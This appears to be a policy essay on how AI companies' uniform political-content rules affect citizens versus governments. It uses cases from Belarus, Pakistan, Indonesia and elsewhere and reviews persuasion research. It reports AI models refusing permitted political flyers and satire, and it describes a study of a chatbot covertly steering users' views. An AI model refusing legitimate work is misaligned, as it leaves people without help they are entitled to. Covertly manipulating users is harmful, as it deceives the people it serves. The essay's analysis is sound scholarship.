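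In Belarus, only parties loyal to President Alexander Lukashenko could contest the parliamentary election of February 2024. The exiled opposition endorsed a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar, which described itself as a 35-year-old from Minsk but was not on the ballot. Opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya wrote that the best thing about him was that "He cannot be arrested!" (Hammer, 2024, *Belarusian opposition endorses AI candidate in parliamentary elections*). The bot was also meant to protect the people who talked to it. Tsikhanouskaya told RTÉ that Belarusians can go to prison for contacting her or commenting on opposition channels, but that asking a chatbot about political prisoners was not a crime (*The Belarusian leader with Irish ties using AI against a dictator*).

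The chatbot Gaspadar ran on ChatGPT, so either OpenAI or the authorities in Minsk could have stopped it. Tsikhanouskaya worried that the regime might forbid ChatGPT. OpenAI's current limits on automated campaign messages would plausibly cover a bot that promotes a candidate's programme, even if the bot exists because real candidates can't stand for election. Such a rule would barely affect Lukashenko, since the only legal parties already support him. This is probably the best example of a uniform rule that could hurt an opposition more than a government, but it is hypothetical because OpenAI isn't known to have interfered with Gaspadar.

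Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in jail for four months when his party broadcast a speech in a clone of his voice in December 2023. The authorities had barred the party from holding rallies and Khan from appearing on radio and television. According to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023), he sent his team notes in shorthand, lawyers expanded them, and software read out the result. The party labelled the speech as AI and played it at the end of a five-hour live stream, which drew more than 4.5 million views. A party official told Dawn that the voice was a "60 to 65 per cent match".

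McKay reports in *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone* that Khan's party used tools from ElevenLabs, which typically asks users to verify a voice before cloning it. Such checks protect people from impostors, but they require the person to have access to a microphone. A prisoner may consent to the cloning and have no way to prove it, while a serving prime minister can record himself at any time. The bigger obstacle for Khan was a seven-hour restriction on social media in Pakistan, which began late that Sunday. The monitoring group NetBlocks detected the restriction and said the pattern matched earlier censorship of Khan and his party.

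All three projects had an organisation behind them. Connectas, an exiled leadership and a former governing party are much weaker than the governments they oppose, but they have staff, lawyers and contacts abroad. A Belarusian factory worker with the same idea would have found it harder to build Gaspadar and much harder to get anyone to notice. Stein, in *Belarus Dissidents Turn to AI Deep Fakes*, credits the campaign's success to how it used global media interest in AI to draw attention to the election, and that would be difficult to repeat.

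### Satirists with their own studio

Trey Parker and Matt Stone, who created the American cartoon *South Park*, can mock a president without any AI company's permission. In July 2025 they ended an episode with a fake public service announcement in which Trump staggers naked through a desert. TheWrap's *‘South Park’ Reveals How That Nude Trump Was Created* describes how the team filmed a stand-in and apparently used deepfake technology only to add Trump's face. Many viewers had assumed that AI made the whole sequence.

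That technology came from Deep Voodoo, a studio that Parker and Stone founded in 2020 with more than twenty computer graphics artists. They paid for it themselves until 2022, when the studio raised $20 million from an investment partnership, TheWrap reported. A likeness rule at OpenAI or Google has almost no effect on people who own a studio like this, so their replacement rate for such a scene is close to one, about as high as any ministry's.

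That supports the view that the divide is between organisations and individuals more than between states and citizens. Parker and Stone, a party's campaign committee and a government press office can all make what a model refuses to. An individual who wants a polished film of her president in the desert depends on what commercial tools allow, unless she has Dedene's skills. As those tools improve, her work presumably gets closer in quality to the studio's, which makes access to them more valuable to her.

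Governments can put pressure on the companies that distribute an organisation's work, a weakness that individuals mostly don't have. AFP's *White House slams South Park episode mocking Trump with AI* (2025) notes that the episode aired days after Parker and Stone reportedly signed a $1.5 billion streaming deal with Paramount, which was waiting for the government to approve a merger. Paramount had just agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. The episode still aired, and the White House responded by calling *South Park* a "fourth-rate show". A less profitable programme might not have been as safe.

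### Refusal compared with arrest

In March 2025 an art student at the Bandung Institute of Technology in Indonesia posted an AI picture of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. Police arrested the student, identified in the press only as SSS, at her boarding house on 6 May, according to Tempo (2025). They released her that Sunday after appeals from her and her parents and an apology to both men, The Jakarta Post reported in *Police release ITB student arrested over indecent meme* (2025).

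The president's spokesman, Hasan Nasbi, had said the student should get guidance instead of punishment (Yaputra, 2025, *ITB student detained over Prabowo-Jokowi kissing meme; Palace responds*), but the police kept the charges open. *The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!*, a statement by the digital rights network SAFEnet, says she was threatened with twelve years in prison. The Jakarta Post warned in its editorial *Satire is protected speech* (2025) that the case might deter many others from posting creative political expression, and pointed out that the picture was still online.

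If the image generator had refused her, she would have lost very little, because she was an art student and could presumably have painted the kiss. The police detained her for several days, and she then faced a possible prison sentence. Her medium wasn't the reason for the danger. In August 2026, Amnesty International Indonesia's *Release citizens arrested for social media posts on Prabowo's Iran statement* (2026) condemned the arrest of two people in West Java over posts and comments about something the president had said, and the statement didn't mention AI.

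Critics faced greater danger in Kenya, where unidentified men seized several young opponents of President William Ruto in December 2024. Some had shared AI images of him in a coffin. Those seized also included Gideon Kibet, a cartoonist known for his silhouettes of the president. The police denied involvement, and several of the missing reappeared in early January. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights had counted 82 abductions since June 2024. Kibet could draw his own images, so a model's refusal would hardly have affected him, but his skill did not protect him from abduction.

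Indian authorities can also have the content itself removed. In September 2025 the Patna High Court ordered the removal of an AI video, posted by the opposition Congress party, in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother reproaches him in a dream. India has since introduced a three-hour deadline for such removals, so later videos may disappear faster.

Where governments punish mockery, punishment constrains people far more than refusals do. People risk it whichever tool they use, and one student's arrest can silence others who never met her. Much also depends on whom they mock. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in *Інструменти штучного інтелекту, що відстоював Хуанг, тепер знімаються у мемах*, mentions Muhammad Adhitya, a 23-year-old Indonesian, among the people making AI content during the Huang scandal. Adhitya makes such content for a living in Indonesia, where police arrested SSS for a single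 picture of her own president.

US law protects most satire of politicians, so a company's refusal may be the only barrier an ordinary user meets. That barrier is usually easy to get around, because several mainstream tools will draw the president.

Refusals do the most damage in countries where people also fear arrest, even though that fear is the bigger problem there, because the alternative to using a model can be more dangerous. If a model had refused to generate the synthetic newsreader El Pana, a Venezuelan journalist could have read the news on camera herself. A simple count of alternatives would have recorded no loss, although she would have risked arrest. The Oversight Board found that models refuse requests to criticize restrictive governments more often than requests to criticize permissive ones, so the people with the most reason to hide behind a synthetic face may also be the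 most likely to be refused help writing its script.

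## How much does making content matter to political influence?

Making political content and getting people to see it are separate problems, as the makers of Venezuela's synthetic newsreaders found, and generative AI mostly helps with the first. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) notes that it has drastically lowered the barriers to creating synthetic content. If those barriers never held speakers back much, a model's refusal hinders them little, and the premise that the lost speech would have mattered politically looks weak.

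*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is and too little to how many people see it. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but even a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload produces plenty of content but has too few readers. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, its operators make fakes with free tools and email examples to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking whether they are real. They seem to want publicity, even from a debunking.

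### Persuasion, flooding and signalling

Propaganda can work without convincing anyone. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) lists several mechanisms that researchers have proposed, including persuasion, capturing attention and signalling that the state is ready to repress. Making content cheaper to produce helps with some of these much more than others.

Persuasion changes what an audience believes or feels, and the quality of the content can matter a good deal. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports experiments with emotionally rousing nationalist videos from China. Viewers expressed more anti-foreign sentiment immediately afterwards and five to seven days later, and they were more likely to sign a petition asking Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. Earlier studies had suggested that Chinese propaganda does little to strengthen nationalism, so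 the rousing style may explain the difference. Making a rousing video used to require a film crew, and AI generators help people without one most with this kind of content.

Repetition also persuades, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Campaigns exploit it by posting the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as CopyPasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when a model rewords the text for each account so that the copies no longer look alike. This rewording helps people who control many accounts, which few ordinary citizens do.

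Flooding means publishing so much other material that people lose sight of the message a government dislikes. The best-known estimate of its scale comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They worked from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, an urban district of under half a million people, which contained 43,757 posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. To get from there to a national figure, they:

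1. allowed for similar accounts outside the leak, which gave about 154,000 posts a year in Zhanggong;
2. applied the district's rate per internet user to the whole province, which gave 10.65 million;
3. applied the province's rate to the whole country, which gave 448 million.

The result depends heavily on whether Zhanggong was typical. Slightly over half the posts appeared on government websites. The other 212 million appeared on commercial sites, where they made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts a year. The article's figure of one in 178 seems to be based on all 448 million posts, including those on government websites.

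Almost none of these posts argued with the government's critics. Most praised the country or the Communist Party's revolutionary history, and they came in bursts around events that could lead to collective action. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to change the subject, but could not measure whether this worked.

Government employees seem to have written most of the 448 million posts China fabricated each year, on top of their regular jobs. If China could already do this by hand, a model would save it labour more than give it a new power. Models do more for smaller operators. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI lets "a lot more firms" sell influence campaigns.

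Citizens have less use for flooding, however easy it gets. Flooding helps someone who wants people to stop discussing a subject, but the organiser of a march needs people to notice one date and place. She also has to compete for attention with everyone else's flood of content. APA's *Vermehrt KI-Slop zu Ukraine und Selenskyj* reports that low-quality AI content on social media has increased markedly over the past year, and that a striking share of it concerns Ukraine.

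When propaganda works as a signal, its content matters less than the government's ability to make everyone sit through it. Haifeng Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a survey experiment in which people in China saw crude, heavy-handed messages from a propaganda campaign then under way. The messages lowered their opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. Huang argues that such propaganda deters dissent in the short term by displaying the state's power, but uses up legitimacy that the regime may need later.

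Making content easier to generate probably adds least here, and might even weaken the signal. A slogan displays a government's strength partly because imposing it on a whole country takes resources that no opponent has. Although anyone can now generate the slogan, only the government can put it on every school wall and at the top of the evening news.

### A Russian site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit almost word for word. After that, they had a language model rewrite stories from a wider range of sources. They didn't always check the model's output, and one article ended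 with a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes about the instructions, such as to favour Republicans and take a cynical tone towards NATO. The company's rules apparently didn't stop its commercial model from doing this.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months, which the researchers used as the baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch. The articles also covered more topics. To see whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible. Something else in the operation may have changed at the same time, but AI very likely explains much of the extra output.

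More articles didn't necessarily mean more influence. The site's successes were a dozen or so carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The bulk content mainly made the site look like a newspaper. In this case, producing articles cheaply gave the site some credibility, but its reach came from politicians and other users who passed the stories on.

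### AI against expert persuaders

In a conversation, unlike in a post, the speaker can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the partner was a person or a model. The table shows how far each kind of human moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the models moved it.

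| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them, but they still lost to the models, mainly because they couldn't write fast enough. The models averaged 294 words a reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

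So within a conversation, the capacity to produce text accounts for most of the advantage. The table also suggests that an ordinary volunteer gains more from a model than an organisation that could hire champion debaters. Switching to a model lets the volunteer move opinion 8.2 points further, and the organisation 4.6. If a rule took the model away from both, the volunteer would lose more, even ignoring the cost of the debaters.

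In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the model raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The effects faded, though. Among participants reached again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A volunteer using the same model would have to find strangers willing to talk that long without pay.

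Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Grok was also among the most permissive models in the Oversight Board's tests, so someone who switches to it after Claude refuses may get a less persuasive text. However, the two studies tested different tasks and probably different versions of the models.

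### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody is paid to discuss politics. They built a chatbot with web search and other features of the popular products, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota took part. After four weeks of getting used to it, participants were split at random into three groups:

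- For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third also used an ordinary chatbot, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

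The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open one.

The main obstacle was getting the message to people. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the users it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, yet 40% of the users never saw the argument. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, whereas conversations about abortion made up 0.04% of the total.

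The effect was small even among people who received the message, at an estimated less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to help. Users whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media accumulate. In this experiment, weekly surveys gave no clear sign that they did.

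Users rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company or government that tried harder to persuade people would risk driving them away.

The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on a chatbot's influence, because participants knew they were in a study and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. Still, it is evidence against the common fear that whoever controls a chatbot can quietly steer a country's politics. For both citizens and states, generating an argument was easier than influencing people with it.

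### Does satire change minds?

Refusing a request for satire reduces a user's political influence only if satire can influence politics. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) addresses the long-running debate over whether it can, using a meta-analysis of 70 studies with 22,969 participants. One of its benchmarks was a message with no relevant information. For AI rules, the right benchmark depends on what a user does when a model won't write her limerick. If she posts nothing, she loses whatever satire achieves compared with silence. If she posts a plain complaint instead, she loses only satire's advantage over plain speech.

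That advantage looks small. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 7,469 participants, found that political satire had no persuasive advantage. *Cognitive emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* (2022), a laboratory experiment, offers a possible reason. People watched three news videos, either all satirical or all regular, on the same topics. The satire aroused positive emotions that pulled attitudes in opposite directions, so viewers ended up with much the same opinions overall. For example, a joke might make people like the speaker more but take the subject less seriously.

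But satire can matter politically without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler. Someone who already despises the president learns from a joke with 50,000 likes that others share her view, which may make her more willing to protest. Governments can also exploit people's beliefs about what others think. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found that propaganda can be better at controlling dissent when it targets these beliefs than when it targets people's own views. A citizen who privately laughs at a slogan may still not protest if she thinks her neighbours believe it.

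Satire under authoritarian rule should have most of its effect this way, because people there hide their opinions. Experiments on it are hard to find, partly because showing people jokes about their ruler could put them at risk. King and colleagues, however, argue that grievances in an autocracy are "obvious and omnipresent", so people learn little from one more. On that view, a caricature threatens a ruler much less than a call to protest does. The police in Indonesia made an arrest over one AI picture, but that may reflect officials' pride more than the picture's effect.

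The number of people who visibly share a joke depends on its reach, and easy generation may make that number weaker evidence of how many people agree. A hundred different posts against a mayor used to suggest that about a hundred people were angry. Once one person can generate them in an afternoon, readers have reason to discount them. This would hurt citizens more than governments, since numbers are often the only strength citizens can show.

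### How do people receive official AI pictures?

There is much more commentary on official AI images than measurement of their effects. The Independent's *Trump’s use of AI images sparks alarm and misinformation fears* reports, in a video headline, that most voters disapprove of the pictures Trump posts, but gives no details of the poll. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told the paper that such content erodes the trust people should be able to place in their government's information. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, believes most viewers can't tell when a video is fake.

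The pictures can work even if people disapprove of them. The people in Haifeng Huang's experiment also thought worse of their government, but they were still less willing to protest. A picture that humiliates an arrested lawyer might deter other protesters in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested this, though, and Americans have much less to fear from their government than Chinese citizens do. Zach Henry, the Republican consultant who praised the White House's memes, said that a fierce reaction also helps them go viral.

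Content also doesn't have to fool viewers to influence them. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India who make political content with AI. These creators wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. If obvious fakes persuade people, rules against deception still let anyone use them for influence, and whoever has the largest audience can benefit most.

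### Would looser rules help states more?

If companies dropped their political restrictions and anyone could make any poster, song or video for free, audiences wouldn't grow to match, so attention would become even scarcer relative to content. A president could publish ten good videos a day to millions of followers, while a student's ten videos would reach only her friends. Looser rules might then favour the state, contrary to the complaint that uniform restrictions weaken citizens.

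One argument is that free AI tools add little to what a state can produce, because it already has designers, speechwriters and camera crews, while they let many citizens produce content they couldn't before. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI to have little effect on public opinion at scale, but think one of its largest political effects will be to ease the limits on what "lower-capacity actors" can produce. Those actors could include a poor country's ministry that lacks designers, as well as citizens. They also expect AI to ease limits on monitoring, which will often help whoever does the monitoring. And they warn that states that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology.

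A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a government publishes ten pieces a week, each seen by a million people, and a citizens' group publishes one, seen by a thousand.

| Case | Government's views | Citizens' views | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before free tools | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Both make ten times as much | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Government makes 10% more, citizens ten times as much | 11,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 to 1 |

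If free tools multiply everyone's output equally, the government gains 90 million views and the citizens 9,000, but the ratio between them stays the same. If the government was already making nearly all the content it wanted, the ratio shifts sharply in the citizens' favour, even though the government still gains about a hundred times as many extra views. The figures in the table hold only if each new piece gets as many viewers as the last. In reality, a government's followers would tire of its videos by the hundredth, which strengthens the reply. But with everybody publishing more, people might not find the student's work, which would weaken the reply.

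The reply seems stronger on production. States and their helpers could produce content in bulk before they had good models, as China's hand-written posts and DC Weekly's copied articles show. The objection is stronger on reach, although citizens can draw on personal trust, which a ministry lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader knows. A good flyer forwarded by a neighbour may be more persuasive than a better one from the government.

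The effect also depends on which rule a company loosens. Letting users write protest flyers mostly helps people without staff, while letting them send a million tailored messages helps whoever has a million addresses, usually a government, a party or a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues see gains for both rich organisations and grassroots groups, and add that model suppliers may gain as well. A company that decides which positions its model will argue for can favour one side in a political contest even when everyone has the same access to the model.

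To decide between the two arguments, researchers would need to count views as well as posts. They could compare official and ordinary accounts before and after a company changed its rules. If ordinary accounts' share of all views of political pictures rose once the rules loosened, citizens gained relative to the state. If official accounts took most of the new views, the objection would be right. The researchers should also count how many different people ran the ordinary accounts that gained views, because a few internet stars could account for the whole increase.

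The effect of OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to allow pictures of public figures would be hard to isolate, because the company released a much better image generator at the same time. Midjourney's block on pictures of Biden and Trump in 2024 would be a cleaner test if no new model was released that week. The social media platforms have the view counts needed.

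## Which other rules have been proposed, and would they work better?

Lawmakers, scholars and the Oversight Board have proposed rules that would treat governments or office-holders differently from everyone else, or would refuse less to all users. Three invented cases help to compare them:

- A press officer at a transport ministry has a chatbot write forty posts in favour of a new toll road, each in the voice of a different commuter.
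- A property developer pays for a flood of AI videos about a part-time local councillor who voted against his tower. Most show her as a snail blocking a road, but one realistic video shows her admitting to a bribe.
- A student makes a realistic video of the president announcing that he will move the capital to his golf club. Her friends know it is a joke, but someone reposts it without her caption and thousands of people take it for news.

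### The case for keeping uniform rules

Uniform rules suit AI models because a model usually can't tell who is using it. The press officer can say he is a commuter. To hold officials to different rules, a company would have to check its users' identities, and dissidents have the most to fear from those checks. Rules that vary by target are easier to apply, since the target's name is usually in the request, but someone still has to decide who counts as powerful. OpenAI's Joanne Jang didn't want her company to make that decision.

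Companies that rank people by status may end up favouring the powerful. Meta's cross-check programme added extra review before removing posts by prominent users, including Donald Trump, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Meta's chief executive. Fortune (2022) reported that the Oversight Board found the programme was "structured to satisfy business interests". Apple made a similar mistake when it exempted professional satirists, but not amateurs, from a ban in its app rules.

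A uniform rule, under which a company declines the same requests from everyone, is also easier to defend against political demands than a list of people users may mock. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes one such demand, an executive order that steers federal purchases towards models with "ideological neutrality" but treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. Brookings suggests that training models to decline some political prompts may help keep the public's trust, though it tested whether chatbots would state opinions, not whether they would write flyers.

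A ban on realistic fakes also protects private people, such as an arrested protester targeted by the White House or a schoolteacher targeted by a crowd of angry parents, and nobody has to work out which attacker is stronger.

As written, uniform rules handle two of the three cases well. Companies already prohibit fake accounts and realistic likenesses made without consent, which covers the forty commuters and the bribe video. The likeness rule would also stop the student's joke, although she could still make it as a cartoon. In practice, each of the press officer's forty requests looks harmless on its own, while a model might openly refuse a resident who wants a flyer against the toll road. Uniform rules are also predictable only if models follow the published text, and the Board found in tests that they often don't.

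### More freedom to mock people in office

American libel law already treats officials differently from private people. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that accused Alabama officials of violence and other wrongdoing. Several of its statements were false. L. B. Sullivan, one of Montgomery's three elected commissioners, sued for libel and won half a million dollars.

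The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that an official can't recover damages for a false statement about his official conduct unless he proves that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Justice William Brennan worried that critics would otherwise withhold even true statements because they might be unable to prove them or afford the trial. The Court later applied the same test to public figures outside government.

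Justice Arthur Goldberg wanted to go further and protect all criticism of official conduct. In a concurrence excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, he pointed out that an official has "equal if not greater access than most private citizens" to the media. He saw no such reason to protect defamation of private people, or defamation about officials' private conduct.

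An AI company could copy this distinction by letting users criticise and caricature anyone in public office for their official conduct, while applying more caution to requests about everyone else. Ministers would then be unable to block mockery by withholding consent, as they can under a consent rule.

The councillor would lose her veto too, and Goldberg's reasoning fits her badly because she may have only 300 followers, while the developer has an advertising budget. The precedent offers no obvious way to exempt her, since Sullivan was also a local official. But it doesn't protect deliberate lies. The developer knows that she never confessed to taking a bribe, so she could sue him over the fake confession video if she can pay a lawyer. The precedent would still protect the snail videos, however many he paid for.

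AI companies would find the legal test hard to apply. A court rules after publication and can hear evidence about what the speaker knew, but a model has to accept or refuse a request beforehand, often from a single sentence. Everyone who asks for an invented scene, including the student, knows it is false, so that knowledge can't distinguish satire from fraud.

A more workable rule would depend on what viewers are likely to believe, as the Supreme Court's decision did in *Hustler v. Falwell*. Users could then mock officials in any form that viewers would recognise as invented, and realistic fakes of officials would fall under the same deception rule as fakes of anyone else. Satirists would keep most of the techniques they need, because caricature seldom depends on realism.

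### Stricter terms for government customers

Companies could also restrict the state directly. A contract could forbid a ministry from posing as citizens, faking pictures of its critics or campaigning for the governing party. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. It also recommends that governments adopt a rule against their AI serving partisan interests.

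In Claude's constitution, Anthropic justifies such limits by noting that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed many soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could remove this check by doing their work, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and applies the principle even to requests from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

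The press officer is a small example of what worries Anthropic. He might once have needed several colleagues to invent forty commuters, and any of them could have objected or told a reporter. With a chatbot, he can do it alone. But colleagues were already a weak check on this kind of work. People are probably much more willing to type a dishonest post than to shoot at a crowd, and Chinese government employees were writing fake citizens' posts in bulk long before chatbots.

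Taken literally, the argument supports refusing the state's requests only when it seeks or uses power illegitimately. If the same ministry wanted a flood warning translated into six languages, refusing would hurt the public without restraining anyone.

The argument also doesn't require a model to take the opposition's side. Opposition movements can seek power illegitimately too, and a model that chose which movements to promote would give its developer a great deal of political influence. But a ruler needs the cooperation of citizens, among others, and flyers and petitions help citizens withhold it together. A model that refused to invent commuters for the ministry but also refused to write a flyer against the road would weaken the check that Anthropic wants to preserve.

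By this reasoning, a model should refuse to help anyone, including the state, seize power illegitimately, and should give lawful organisers the same ordinary help as other users, whether they support or oppose the government. The Claude models that refused so many of the Board's flyers date from 2025, before Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026, so their refusals are poor evidence of how that constitution works in practice.

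Abiri notes that models for the US military may not be trained on the same constitution. He also objects that a private company has no democratic authority to settle such questions, however carefully it reasons. A commentary in Lawfare similarly argues that Anthropic overstates the constitution's legitimacy and downplays where the power to shape the model lies. The University of Oxford (2026) published a comment regretting that the constitution does not clearly integrate some human rights.

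Abiri wants public institutions to decide instead, and points out that Anthropic has already tried asking the public. In 2023 about a thousand Americans proposed principles for a model, and the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. A legislature could likewise write limits on official propaganda into procurement law. Every vendor would then have to offer the same terms, so the government could not punish one company for insisting on them, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

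But a government that wants to pose as its own citizens is unlikely to support such a law, and if one passes, it can download an open-weight model. Forethought advises buying military AI from several providers so that no single supplier becomes too powerful, but this could also help officials get around one company's refusal. Stricter terms would probably work best in the countries that need them least, because courts and parliaments there already restrain the executive.

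### Labels that official accounts must use

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (US Congress, 2025), a House bill introduced by one Democrat and one Republican, would require federal officials, including the president and vice president, to put a prominent disclaimer on AI-generated or AI-altered content they publish. Each disclaimer would have to explain briefly how the official's staff made or altered the content and with what technology. The sponsors present the bill as a way to protect public trust in official information (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content*, 2025).

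This approach requires nothing of citizens and, unlike California's law on election fakes, does not restrict satirists. Under the House bill, the White House could still have published its edited picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, but would have had to disclose the edit. Senator Brian Schatz's bill, described in Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026), is meant to put clear labels on AI-made material in general.

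The House bill has some large gaps. It exempts routine text that agency staff review before publication, which might cover the press officer's posts if he worked for a federal agency. Even if he had to label them, readers would learn that AI had helped write the posts but not that a ministry had. A rule requiring officials to identify themselves would work much better in his case. The bill exempts posts on personal accounts only if they are unrelated to official duties, so a president's posts about policy on his own social network would seem to need labels.

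Enforcement would depend heavily on the officials themselves. The president or an agency head would have to retract unlabelled content and try to send a correction to the same audience. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, could also find a violation and order corrective action. Officials could face discipline, but the bill contains no fines and gives the person in the picture no right to sue.

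Labels also don't fully undo a fake. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The second experiment had 275 participants:

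| Warning before the video | Average rating, fake video | Average rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A comparison group, for whom background noise hid the confession, averaged −0.29. Relative to that group, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the fake's effect. The rest persisted even among people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a clue within a story.

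If real voters react similarly, a label on the bribe video would help the councillor without clearing her name. The warnings also made people less sure of a real confession. An official caught on camera could exploit this by claiming the footage was fake.

Labels on text may do even less to weaken propaganda. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label somewhat reduced readers' trust in a text about a policy and their interest in the policy, but didn't significantly change their support for it. A labelled government post might therefore persuade people about as well as an unlabelled one.

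The House bill would not require a label on the student's video, since she isn't an official. If viewers got used to seeing labels on officials' fakes, they might take her unlabelled video more seriously.

### Publishing exceptions, requests and reasons

Companies could publish every rule they waive for a government customer, leaving out only secret operational details. At present, outsiders often can't tell which rules apply to whom. For example, Anthropic's court complaint against the government seems to describe more flexibility towards the military than its published usage policy does, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*.

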